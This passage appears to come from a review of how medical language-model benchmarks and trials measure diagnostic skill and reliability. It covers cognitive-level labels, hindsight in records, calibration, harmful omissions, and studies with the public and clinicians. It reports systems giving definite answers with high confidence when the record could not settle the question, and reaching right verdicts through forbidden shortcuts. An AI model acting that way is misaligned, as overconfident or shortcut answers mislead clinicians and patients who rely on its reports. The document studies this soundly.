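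Cecilio-Fernandes, Kerdijk and colleagues (2018), in *Comparison of the level of cognitive processing*, classified 4,800 questions from the progress test that Dutch medical students take four times a year. They counted a question as higher-order if students had to apply, analyse or evaluate what they knew. Of the 1,138 questions with a patient case, 98.1% were higher-order, compared with 33.7% of the 3,662 without one. If the same percentages held for the benchmarks, nearly all of MedQA and perhaps a third of MedMCQA would be above Zhou's lowest level. The 98.1% may be somewhat too high, because one person labelled almost all the questions and the definition of higher-order included having to reason about the case.

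Some evidence supports the other side. *Dissecting Role Cognition in Medical LLMs via Neuronal Ablation* (2025) used GPT-4o to sort MedQA's questions by Bloom's levels, and the model placed most of them under remembering or understanding. This agrees with Zhou and colleagues, but it is one model's classification against the judgment of people who teach and examine students.

Both views could be right, because the level of a question depends partly on who is answering it. In *Examining Bloom's Taxonomy in Multiple Choice Questions* (2021), Stringer, Santen and colleagues gave 137 first-year medical students 20 practice questions about hormones and asked them to label each as higher- or lower-order. A panel of clinicians and educators had already agreed that ten were higher-order and ten were lower-order. Students who got a question wrong had about three times the odds of calling it higher-order,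 compared with students who got it right. Nearly all the students correctly answered one question that the panel considered higher-order, and 81% of the students called it lower-order. The researchers think that these students recognised a familiar pattern and did not need to analyse anything.

Language models have read far more vignettes than any student, so they may well answer many by recognition. If so, Zhou's label suits the models better than the educators' label. But a model could also recognise the pattern of a common disease in an admission record, which would make the hospital task low-level too.

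Students' scores don't always fall from the lower level to the higher one either. *Development of cognitive processing and judgments of knowledge in medical students* (Cecilio-Fernandes, Kerdijk and colleagues, 2016) compared results on simple questions and vignettes from the same Dutch test. Students did better on the simple questions before and at the start of their clinical training, but better on the vignettes by their third clinical year. Among MultiCogEval's models, the weakest likewise did better on simple questions and the strongest on vignettes, which are the higher level under the educators' labels.

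### Facts the hospital learned later

A model working through an admission has to match the discharge diagnosis, which doctors reached after days of results, treatment and sometimes surgery. *MTDiag* (2026), a set of simulated consultations built from the Boston records, therefore separates two groups of patients. For people who went home from the emergency department, the right answer is the emergency doctor's diagnosis. For people who were admitted, it is the discharge diagnosis, and the model gets a fuller history. *MTDiag* argues that it would be unfair to expect a model with only the initial information to reach a diagnosis that the emergency doctors couldn't yet make.

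EarlyDx gives an idea of how often the evidence available at admission supports the recorded diagnoses. Li and colleagues took 154,834 emergency visits that ended in admission, cut off each record at admission, and had a language model check whether the remaining evidence supported each diagnosis.

| Evidence at admission | Share of 242,729 diagnoses |
|---|---|
| A specific finding supports the diagnosis | 32.7% |
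| Only indirect signs support it, such as a related medicine | 37.0% |
| Nothing in the record supports it | 30.4% |

The diagnoses in the last row depended on information such as cultures that came back later or scans from another hospital. These were emergency department diagnoses. Discharge diagnoses are made later still, so they would probably do worse on the same check.

The models tested in MultiCogEval are not quite in this position, because they can request results from the stored record. Zhou and colleagues do not say how much of the stay those results cover. Even if the results cover the whole stay, a model can't request what a surgeon saw or how the patient responded to an antibiotic. When the diagnosis depended on such facts, a careful model would get the case wrong.

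Scoring against recorded diagnoses also penalises reasonable doubt. Li and colleagues had a clinician diagnose 1,000 of their patients from the same records. The clinician listed 2.6 diagnoses per patient, while the answer key had about 1.4, and only 20% of the clinician's diagnoses matched well-supported ones in the key. Billing data don't record diseases that a doctor sensibly considers and then rules out, so listing one counts as a mistake.

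A case can also be easier when its description was written in hindsight. Models tested on MultiCogEval read a history taken from the patient's notes, which in MIMIC-IV means the discharge summary, written by someone who already knew the diagnosis. Zhu and colleagues measured how much this could help by giving four models different descriptions of the same 1,053 emergency patients and having them choose among 50 disease groups.

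| What the model read | Right diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Triage record and earlier medical history | 25.4% |
| A language model's summary of the patient before admission, based on later notes | 39.7% |
| The history from the discharge summary | 45.3% |

The gaps were nearly as large in a second group of 1,091 patients. Deleting the names of diagnoses didn't shrink them, because other words still gave away the answer, such as "melena" (black stools) for bleeding in the gut. Zhu and colleagues call the gap an upper limit on the effect of hindsight, because MIMIC-IV has no notes written at the bedside and some of the extra detail may be what any doctor would have learned by asking the patient.

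Findings from physical examinations at discharge are one kind of hindsight that is easy to remove. *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (2026), a dataset that turns the discharge summaries into searchable tables, separates these examinations from those at admission. When its developers used it to rebuild the full-information version of Hager's test without the discharge findings, every model did as well as before or better.

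Errors in the answer key lower the hospital score, and patient histories written afterwards raise it. Nobody has measured the net effect for MultiCogEval, so the 21-point gap could either understate or overstate the difference between the levels.

### Doctors' scores fall too

The four clinicians who tried a sample of MultiCogEval's items also did worse at each successive level, and Zhou and colleagues take this as evidence that their levels are valid.

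The doctors' results show that the tasks get harder from level to level, but a task can be hard for reasons unrelated to the level of thinking it requires. Most doctors could plan the care of an ordinary pneumonia, which takes judgement, but would fail to name the enzyme missing in a disease that affects one person in 200,000, which is pure recall. The results still give the order of the levels some support, because something would have been wrong with it if doctors had found the admissions easiest.

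Data from students suggest that a question's difficulty is only loosely related to its cognitive level. In the study of 119 progress test questions from Brazil, final-year students got 29% of the low-level questions wrong, 34% of the intermediate ones and 36% of the high-level ones, and these differences could easily be due to chance. Judgements of difficulty are also unreliable. In the same study, a panel of experts predicted the right category of difficulty for only 54% of the questions.

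The clinicians' results also weaken the evidence that models reason worse at higher levels. From the low level to the high level, the clinicians' scores fell by 45 points and GPT-4o's by 52. The two falls are not on quite the same scale, but if trained doctors lose that much, most of GPT-4o's loss may come from the tasks. To show that models reason worse at higher levels, a study would have to find that their scores fall clearly more than doctors' scores on the same items, and four doctors and 20 admissions are too few to show that.

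### What the scores can still show

Comparisons between models at the same level are much more reliable, because the models faced the same tasks, settings and answer key. Zhu and colleagues tested this with six agents that ordered examinations before making a diagnosis. Reading the summary raised their scores by an average of 7.2 points over the triage version, and reading the discharge history raised them by 12.5. The order of the agents hardly changed. Only one of the 15 possible pairs changed places between the summary and triage versions (rank correlation 0.87). Li and colleagues likewise found that their ranking stayed the same under a stricter answer key confirmed by clinicians.

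Changes of rank between levels also show that the new level affects some models differently from others, since a hospital task that simply halved every score would leave their order unchanged. Llama3-Med42-70B, a medically fine-tuned version of Llama3-70B, beat the original model on exam questions but lost to it on admissions, and rescaling each level's scores would not change that.

However, a change of rank doesn't show what caused it. Among the six models in the table, plain Llama3-70B ranks higher on full-path accuracy than on exam questions, but only because it ordered more examinations. Llama3-Med42-70B could rank lower on full-path accuracy only because it ordered fewer. This can't be ruled out because Zhou and colleagues don't report end-point accuracy for the medical models.

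### The same patient at every level

A better design would use the same patients at each level and change one thing at a time. The patient with four days of upper abdominal pain could appear in four versions.

| What the model gets | What is new |
|---|---|
| The important findings and four diseases to choose from | |
| The important findings and no list | The model has to think of the disease |
| The whole record, including irrelevant results | The model has to pick out what matters |
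| The history only | The model has to order the examinations |

If the scoring rule, settings and answer key stayed the same throughout, each fall in score would have one main cause. Parts of this already exist. Hager's two versions roughly match the last two rows, and the models' scores fell 11 to 13 points between them. *Hx2Dx* (2026) also uses each case both as a complete record and as an encounter that the model has to conduct. It was designed to test whether weaker models fail because they never obtain the decisive findings or because they misread them, which a single score cannot show.

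Pure recall questions don't fit this scheme because they don't involve a patient. The nearest equivalent is a question about the same disease, such as which enzyme rises in pancreatitis.

### Doctors on the same scale

Doctors could take every version of the test under the same rules, so that each model score can be compared with a human score. A drop in the model's score between versions would then count against the model only if doctors' scores dropped less.

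In a small example from EarlyDx, Li and colleagues divided the well-supported diagnoses into those that appeared word for word in the record (43%) and those that a reader had to infer. Models without extra training found 37% to 65% of the stated diagnoses but only 3% to 31% of the inferred ones. The clinician found 45% of the stated diagnoses and 48% of the inferred ones. The patients, answer key and scoring were the same for both kinds, and the clinician's scores show that the inferred diagnoses are not simply harder. This is much better evidence that models are weak at inference than a fall in scores between MultiCogEval's levels. The figures need checking, though, because the paper also gives the clinician's overall success on these diagnoses as 68%, which cannot be an average of 45% and 48%.

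The choice of doctors matters too, since the Dutch students' results suggest that first-year and third-year trainees would put the same two levels in opposite orders. Human difficulty may also be a poor guide to what is hard for a machine. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) found that models' judgements of how hard questions would be for students agreed with each other more than with the students' actual results. That study examined models' opinions, not their scores, but it is a reason to use doctors as a point of comparison and not as proof that one level is higher than another.

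### Separating ability from difficulty

Item response theory, which many large educational tests use, estimates how able each candidate is and how difficult each question is at the same time. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Competency, Not Performance*, applied it to 71 language models. In the version they used, the probability that a model answers a question correctly is

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (θ − b)))

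Here θ is the model's ability and b is the question's difficulty, both on the same scale. When they are equal, the model has an even chance of answering correctly. The question's discrimination, a, measures how sharply that chance rises with ability. When a is high, slightly stronger models do far better on the question than slightly weaker ones.

Take two invented tests, one with questions of difficulty −1 and one with questions of difficulty 1, and let a be 1 throughout.

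| | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Model A (ability 0) | 73% | 27% |
| Model B (ability 2) | 95% | 73% |

Model A's score falls by 46 points although its ability is the same in both columns. A score of 73% also reflects a different level of ability on each test, which is why Luo and colleagues argue that 70% on MedQA and 70% on a specialist exam do not show the same skill. Suppose Model C also gets 73% on the easy test but only 10% on the hard one. A model of its ability should get 27% on the hard test, so the 17-point shortfall is evidence that something in that test is a particular problem for Model C.

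The same analysis could cover MultiCogEval's exam questions and admissions together, with each admission marked right or wrong on the final diagnosis. It would show which models do worse on admissions than their exam answers predict, but not whether language models as a group are weak at admissions. The probability of a correct answer depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty, so a weakness shared by every model would look the same as harder cases. Separating the two would require including doctors' answers to the same items in the analysis. If doctors did as well as a model on the exam questions and much better on the admissions, the difference would come from the model's weakness rather than the difficulty of the cases.

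The method assumes that one ability underlies all the answers, which is doubtful for a mixture of exam questions and hospital admissions. For each of 11 medical topics, Luo and colleagues tested statistically whether a single trait could explain which models got which questions right. They kept only the 645 of their 1,100 questions that passed. Models' abilities also varied by topic. GPT-5, the strongest overall, had an ability of 2.96 in neurology and behaviour but 1.05 in communication, where Kimi-K2, a weaker model overall, reached 2.04.

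The benefits so far are modest. Using the remaining questions, the method correctly predicted 83.3% of held-out answers, but Luo and colleagues give no figure for a simpler method. Its rankings matched outside benchmarks slightly better than rankings by plain accuracy did in four of six comparisons and equally well in the other two, but no difference was statistically significant.

Difficulty estimates also take a lot of data. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) explains that the share of models that fail a question is not enough, because a failure by a strong model is stronger evidence that the question is hard than a failure by a weak one. Its method needs models with a wide range of abilities, which MultiCogEval has, and up to 32 attempts by each model at each item. For 2,176 admissions, that could mean almost 70,000 simulated hospital stays per model. A few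 hundred admissions would be more realistic, and doctors could attempt some of the same ones.

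## What do the scores say about reliability with real patients?

Two models with the same accuracy can differ in reliability. Suppose each names the right disease for 80 of the same 100 patients. One gets the same 20 patients wrong on every run, reports low confidence for most of them, and errs mainly by suggesting an unnecessary scan. The other gets a different 20 wrong each time, always sounds certain, and occasionally recommends sending home a patient with a blood clot in the lung. A doctor could work with the first by checking its low-confidence answers, but would have to check every answer from the second.

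Most of the scores in the earlier sections are averages that don't distinguish between these two models. The evidence on reliability comes from other studies, most from 2026, which examine whether a model answers the same case the same way each time, whether its stated confidence tracks how often it is right, how much harm its mistakes could do, and what happens when people use it.

### The same case twice

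Zhou and colleagues ran their hospital task three times and got almost the same averages. This is reassuring about the scores but is weak evidence of reliability for individual patients, because a model can reach the same average by getting different people right each time. *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a stricter measure, the share of cases that a system gets right on every one of several attempts. A system that is right 76% of the time and makes mistakes at random would get only 44% of cases right three times in a row (0.76 × 0.76 × 0.76). If it always failed on the same patients, the figure would stay at 76%.

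Two doctors will describe the same patient differently. *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, a review of robustness tests, uses "robustness" for a model's ability to cope with such differences and "reliability" for the consistency of the output itself. Hager and colleagues found that diagnoses changed with the wording of the prompt and the order in which results were given, but the models they tested date from 2023.

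Newer models have the same weakness. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark from questions that Stanford doctors had sent electronically to specialists. For each of 100 cases, specialists chose ten changes that should not affect the advice, such as an extra item of medical history. Every model scored lower on the changed versions. Scores fell less for tools that search medical sources before answering than for general models.

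A stress test published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026 removed images and altered other inputs. Its models were already dated by then, so it is more useful as a method than as evidence about current systems. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* uses a design that would also suit newer models. It starts with MedQA questions that a model has answered correctly and then tries to make the model fail, so a new mistake points to brittleness rather than a gap in knowledge.

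Consistency isn't enough to make a model reliable either. *Performance Gaps and Optimization Strategies in Chinese Medical Large Language Models* (2026) covers ten models tested in 2024 on MedBench, a large Chinese benchmark. On medical knowledge questions, their accuracy was 0.86 and their consistency when the answer options were shuffled was 0.94. By the paper's definitions, consistency can be higher than accuracy only if the models gave the same wrong answer every time to some questions.

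### Knowing when the record can't settle it

Calibration is the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. Chatrath and colleagues measured it for 16 systems, each a model combined with software that lets it use tools. The systems audited MIMIC-IV records after the fact and had to search each record themselves. The test covered 25 kinds of question, with 30 patients for each kind.

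One question is whether a patient in intensive care developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The system has to find the patient's usual level of creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys clear, and check whether it rose by at least 0.3 milligrams per decilitre or reached at least 1.5 times the usual level. The system can answer yes or no, or give one of two other verdicts. If the hospital measured creatinine only once after the scan and found no rise, the right verdict is that data are lacking. If the patient was already on long-term dialysis, the thresholds don't apply and the right verdict is that the case is medically ambiguous.

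Each system also states its confidence in its verdict. To calculate the calibration error, the team sorts the answers into ten bands of confidence and compares each band's average confidence with the share of its answers that were right:

calibration error = sum over bands of (share of answers in the band) × |average confidence − share right|

Suppose a system gives 60 of 100 answers with 95% confidence and gets 75% of them right, and gives the other 40 with 70% confidence and gets 70% right. Its calibration error is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0, or 0.12. A perfectly calibrated system has an error of 0.

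| System | Right verdict | Right, with no forbidden shortcut | Yes or no when the record can't settle it | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 76.1% | 71.3% | 38.7% | 0.090 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.6% | 70.0% | 32.0% | 0.064 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.9% | 65.6% | 30.7% | 0.046 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.2% | 67.5% | 31.3% | 0.194 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.7% | 57.9% | 21.3% | 0.256 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 66.5% | 54.1% | 52.7% | 0.156 |

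These six systems differ by fewer than ten points in accuracy, but the largest calibration error is more than five times the smallest. A newer model isn't necessarily better calibrated, since GPT-5.6 Sol's error is about twice GPT-5.5's. All 16 systems often answered yes or no when they should have deferred. The opposite mistake, deferring when the record settled the question, was much rarer, at 7% to 17%.

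One patient in the study had liver cirrhosis, confusion caused by the liver disease, and fluid in the abdomen. An infection of that fluid can set off the confusion, but the hospital never took a sample, so the record can't confirm or rule out an infection. Thirteen of the 16 systems still gave a definite answer, with 78% to 100% confidence. Seven of those answers were that infection had been excluded. The other three systems correctly deferred, with confidence of 95%, 50% and 0%.

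Clinicians listed such shortcuts for each kind of question, and the third column of the table counts only correct verdicts that avoided them. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score drops by almost 15 points when the others are excluded. End-point accuracy on simulated admissions also doesn't show whether a model reached the right answer through a shortcut.

A system that always gave 76% as its confidence and was right 76% of the time would have a calibration error of zero, but its confidence wouldn't help a doctor choose which answers to check. The Gemini systems had nearly the same problem because they used only a few different confidence values, and those values also didn't match their accuracy.

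The answer key may also be unreliable. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro produced it by majority vote, using detailed rules that the systems under test didn't see. GPT-5.5 also judged the shortcuts, and it came first in the ranking. Clinicians agreed with the key in 64 of 70 sampled cases, but they worked from the three models' reports, not the raw records. In a smaller sample, two clinicians agreed with each other only 80% of the time, so a score of 76% may be closer to the achievable maximum than it looks. The finding that systems answer too definitely is more reliable, because the tendency appears in every system and is large in most.

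### Mistakes of omission

In the MedBench analysis, three experts sorted 11,909 faulty answers into eight types. Omissions were the most common, at 39.7%, followed by faulty causal reasoning (17.1%) and invented content (16.1%). Among the errors in complex reasoning, 96.3% were omissions.

That last figure is the share of errors that were omissions. The paper's abstract calls it an omission rate, which suggests that models left something out of nearly every answer. The paper describes the same counts as errors in one place and as all responses in another, so it can show how the models' failures are distributed but not how often they fail.

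Many of these omissions are also trivial. In one example from the paper, the model answers a question about the symptoms of intestinal tuberculosis. It lists fever, night sweats, weight loss, abdominal pain, diarrhoea, constipation and a lump in the abdomen, describes several of them in detail, and adds signs of a blocked bowel. The answer counts as an error of omission because it leaves out anaemia, one of the required points, though a doctor would hardly notice.

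Wu and colleagues designed NOHARM to separate such gaps from dangerous ones. For each Stanford case, they listed the actions a doctor might plausibly take, 4,249 in all. Three board-certified physicians rated every action from 1 to 9 according to how far its benefit outweighs its harm. A model makes an error of omission if it leaves out an action rated 7 or higher, and an error of commission if it recommends one rated 3 or lower. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated the action at the extreme end of the scale.

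Depending on the model, 2.9% to 24.6% of cases contained a potentially severe error. Tools that search medical sources before answering had the lowest rates. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. For comparison, the team also scored an imaginary adviser who recommends nothing, which could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases. The worst model's rate was closer to that figure than to the best system's rate.

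These results support Zhou and colleagues' argument that a model's omissions matter most. They also suggest that examination recall would be a better measure if it weighted each skipped examination by a harm rating. A model would then lose little for skipping a routine sodium test and a great deal for skipping the examination on which the patient's safety depends.

These harms are potential because they would occur only if a doctor carried out the model's plan and did nothing else. The program that matched the answers to the list also often marked an action as missing when the answer implied it without stating it. Many of the omissions were advice to the patient or arrangements for follow-up, which a model may have left to the doctor. The true rate of dangerous advice is probably lower than these figures, but the differences between models should be more reliable.

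Automated harm scores need particular care. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), which uses several language models to grade answers for harm, cites a finding by Nasser that such judges barely agreed on absolute scores (0.042, where 1 is perfect agreement). NOHARM avoids most of this problem because physicians decided how harmful each action was, and the grading model only had to recognise the actions in the text. The model agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another (0.80 and 0.78).

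Some severe errors come from misjudging urgency. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested the consumer health tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026 on 60 vignettes, each under 16 conditions. The tool rated 52% of emergencies as less urgent than they were, including cases of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes. On Mehandru's emergency department notes, models made the opposite error and would have admitted too many people. A model that is cautious in one setting may therefore not be cautious in another, although the two studies also tested different systems.

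### What happens when the public asks

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, the largest study of members of the public, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 UK adults written scenarios of someone falling ill at home. Participants had to choose what to do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they had considered. Three groups used a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they would normally use, mostly an internet search or their own knowledge.

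| | Share naming at least one relevant condition |
|---|---|
| Model given the whole scenario | 90.8% to 99.2% |
| Model during its conversation with a participant | 65.7% to 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer, with a model's help | Under 34.5% |

The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with participants who used the models. All four groups chose the right next step about 43% of the time, with no significant difference between them. Working alone, the models named conditions well but chose the right course of action, the decision that mattered most to the patient, in only 56.3% of cases.

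The team read 30 of the conversations to see what went wrong. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information needed to identify the condition, though more symptoms came out later in seven of those conversations. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, only a third of them correct, and participants were barely better than chance at picking out the correct ones. In one extreme case, two people described symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, and the model told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

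Exam scores did not predict these results. Bean and colleagues picked 236 MedQA questions on the same conditions and compared each model's score on them with the results of the people who used it. In several scenarios, the model got more than 80% of the questions right while fewer than 20% of its users succeeded. The team then replaced the participants with language models that played the patient. These simulated users did better than the real people, and the two groups' results were only weakly related.

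All three models are now old. A newer one might ask better questions, which could reduce the first drop in the table, from the whole scenario to the conversation. It would do less for the second, where people saw the right answer but left it out of their own. The participants also weren't ill. Someone in real pain may describe it more fully than a volunteer working from a written scenario, or may be more frightened and less clear.

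Medical training seems to help people use a language model. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial in which 34 students worked with a model and 34 without. Those with the model ranked the right diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for the others. For a rare disease that inflames the blood vessels, the figures were 85.3% and 0%. The students presumably knew which findings to give the model and could recognise a good suggestion, but a trial of 68 students and a handful of cases from one specialty can't confirm this.

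### Trials with doctors

The NOHARM team also ran a randomised study with 101 American physicians. Each wrote plans for six of the cases, two using only conventional resources, two with GPT-5.4 available to chat, and two using anything they liked. Plans were better when a model was available. But the physicians exchanged an average of only 1.8 messages with it, often left its good suggestions out of their plans, and still scored below leading models working alone. If they had included everything appropriate that GPT-5.4 suggested, their scores would have risen above the model's.

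Like Bean's scenarios, these cases had no real patients whose outcomes could be measured. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, measured real patients' outcomes. Their trial ran from April to July 2025 in 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, where clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma, provide most of the care. The team randomly assigned 103 officers to work with or without a system based on GPT-4o. The system read the officer's notes during the visit and showed a green, yellow or red signal, with advice.

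The main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with the same symptoms, an unplanned hospital visit, a missed diagnosis and death. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the assisted group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group. After adjustment for the clinic and the officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with assistance. The adjustment changed the direction of the result because the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic, for example, had 329 patients in the assisted group and only 24 in the control group. The plausible range for the odds ratio is 0.55 to 1.08, so the system may have prevented a fair number of failures or none.

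Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits did rate the diagnoses, notes and treatment plans better in the group that used the system. They also judged 918 of 1,000 red alerts definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 42 at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Officers fully followed the advice in only 195 of these 1,000 visits, and the experts thought the officers' decision to follow, adapt or ignore it was justified in 284. Much of the system's good advice therefore never reached patients, as in the American study.

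The independent reviewers attributed none of the 33 serious adverse events, including six deaths, to the system. That is encouraging, but the trial was far too small to detect a rare harm. The team estimated that detecting modest differences in hospital admissions and deaths would take more than 100,000 patients. If a system gave dangerous advice in one of every 10,000 visits, a trial of this size would probably include one such case or none.

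Treatment failure was also rare. About 98% of patients in each group recovered without trouble, so even an excellent model had little room to improve outcomes within two weeks. The trial's clinics already had regular audits and feedback, so a poorly supervised clinic might benefit more. Other teams are starting with smaller studies, such as *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), which tested such a system in a primary care clinic. Feasibility studies can show whether a system works safely enough in practice to justify a trial, but they don't usually show whether patients do better.

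### The patients missing from the records

Most people who see a doctor go home the same day. MultiCogEval, MIRA and Brodeur's emergency study include only admitted patients, so they can't show whether a model flags possible serious disease in everyone.

Suppose a model recognises 95% of patients who have a blood clot in the lung and wrongly suspects one in 5% of those who don't. In a benchmark where one patient in eight has a clot, about 73% of its warnings are right, but in a clinic where one patient in 1,000 has one, about 2% are. In that clinic, the same model would send about 50 people for unneeded scans for every clot it found.

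The Boston records also reflect one hospital's practices. MultiCogEval, Hager, Ferber and CliniCARE-Bench all use cases from these records, and Brodeur's emergency patients in *Science* came from the same hospital, so these tests don't independently confirm each other. A model suited to the way that hospital's doctors write notes, order panels and decide whom to admit could do well on all of them and worse elsewhere. NOHARM's Stanford cases broaden the evidence somewhat, but Stanford is another wealthy American teaching hospital.

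About 38% of patients in the Nairobi trial were under 18 and only 1.5% were over 55, whereas MIMIC-IV includes only adults. The Kenyan team also had to write instructions that steered GPT-4o towards national treatment guidelines, and a score on MIMIC-IV's Boston records doesn't measure how well a model follows those guidelines.

Tests that use stored records also leave out the effects of delay. In a simulated admission, the result of a culture that took the laboratory two days comes back at once. The model can also order scans one by one for a patient with a failing gallbladder, whereas a real patient might get worse during the wait, and the scanner might be busy with someone else.

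A model tested on admission records can't affect what happens to the patient. If it chooses the wrong antibiotic, the next day's white cell count still reflects the treatment the Boston doctors gave. A benchmark can mark the choice as wrong, but it can hardly test whether the model would notice that the patient wasn't improving and correct itself. That ability may matter more to safety than getting the first choice right.

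### A hospital that responds

Luo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A clinical environment simulator for dynamic AI evaluation*, propose a digital hospital in which each of the model's decisions affects what happens next. A hospital engine tracks beds, staff workload and equipment, and a patient engine simulates how the disease progresses and how the patient responds to what the model does. The model works through a realistic record system, and its score reflects both patient outcomes and how well the hospital runs.

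This would allow tests that are impossible with stored records. A patient could deteriorate because a diagnosis came late. A thorough workup for one patient could use up scanner time that another needed. Testers could also create several emergencies at once, or make part of the system fail, to see how the model responds.

The hospital engine should be easier to build, since hospitals know how many beds they have and how long a scan takes. The patient engine has to predict how someone would have responded to a treatment they never received, and no record exists to check that prediction against. Developers could replay real admissions with the treatment the patients received and see whether the simulated course matches the recorded one. But a simulator that passed this check could still be wrong about the effects of unusual decisions a model might make, which matter most in a safety test.

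Bean's simulated users were easier to help than real people, and a digital hospital full of cooperative patients could inflate a model's scores in the same way. A simulator could find dangerous behaviour cheaply before anyone is exposed to it, but its scores would need checking against trials like the Kenyan one before a hospital relied on them.
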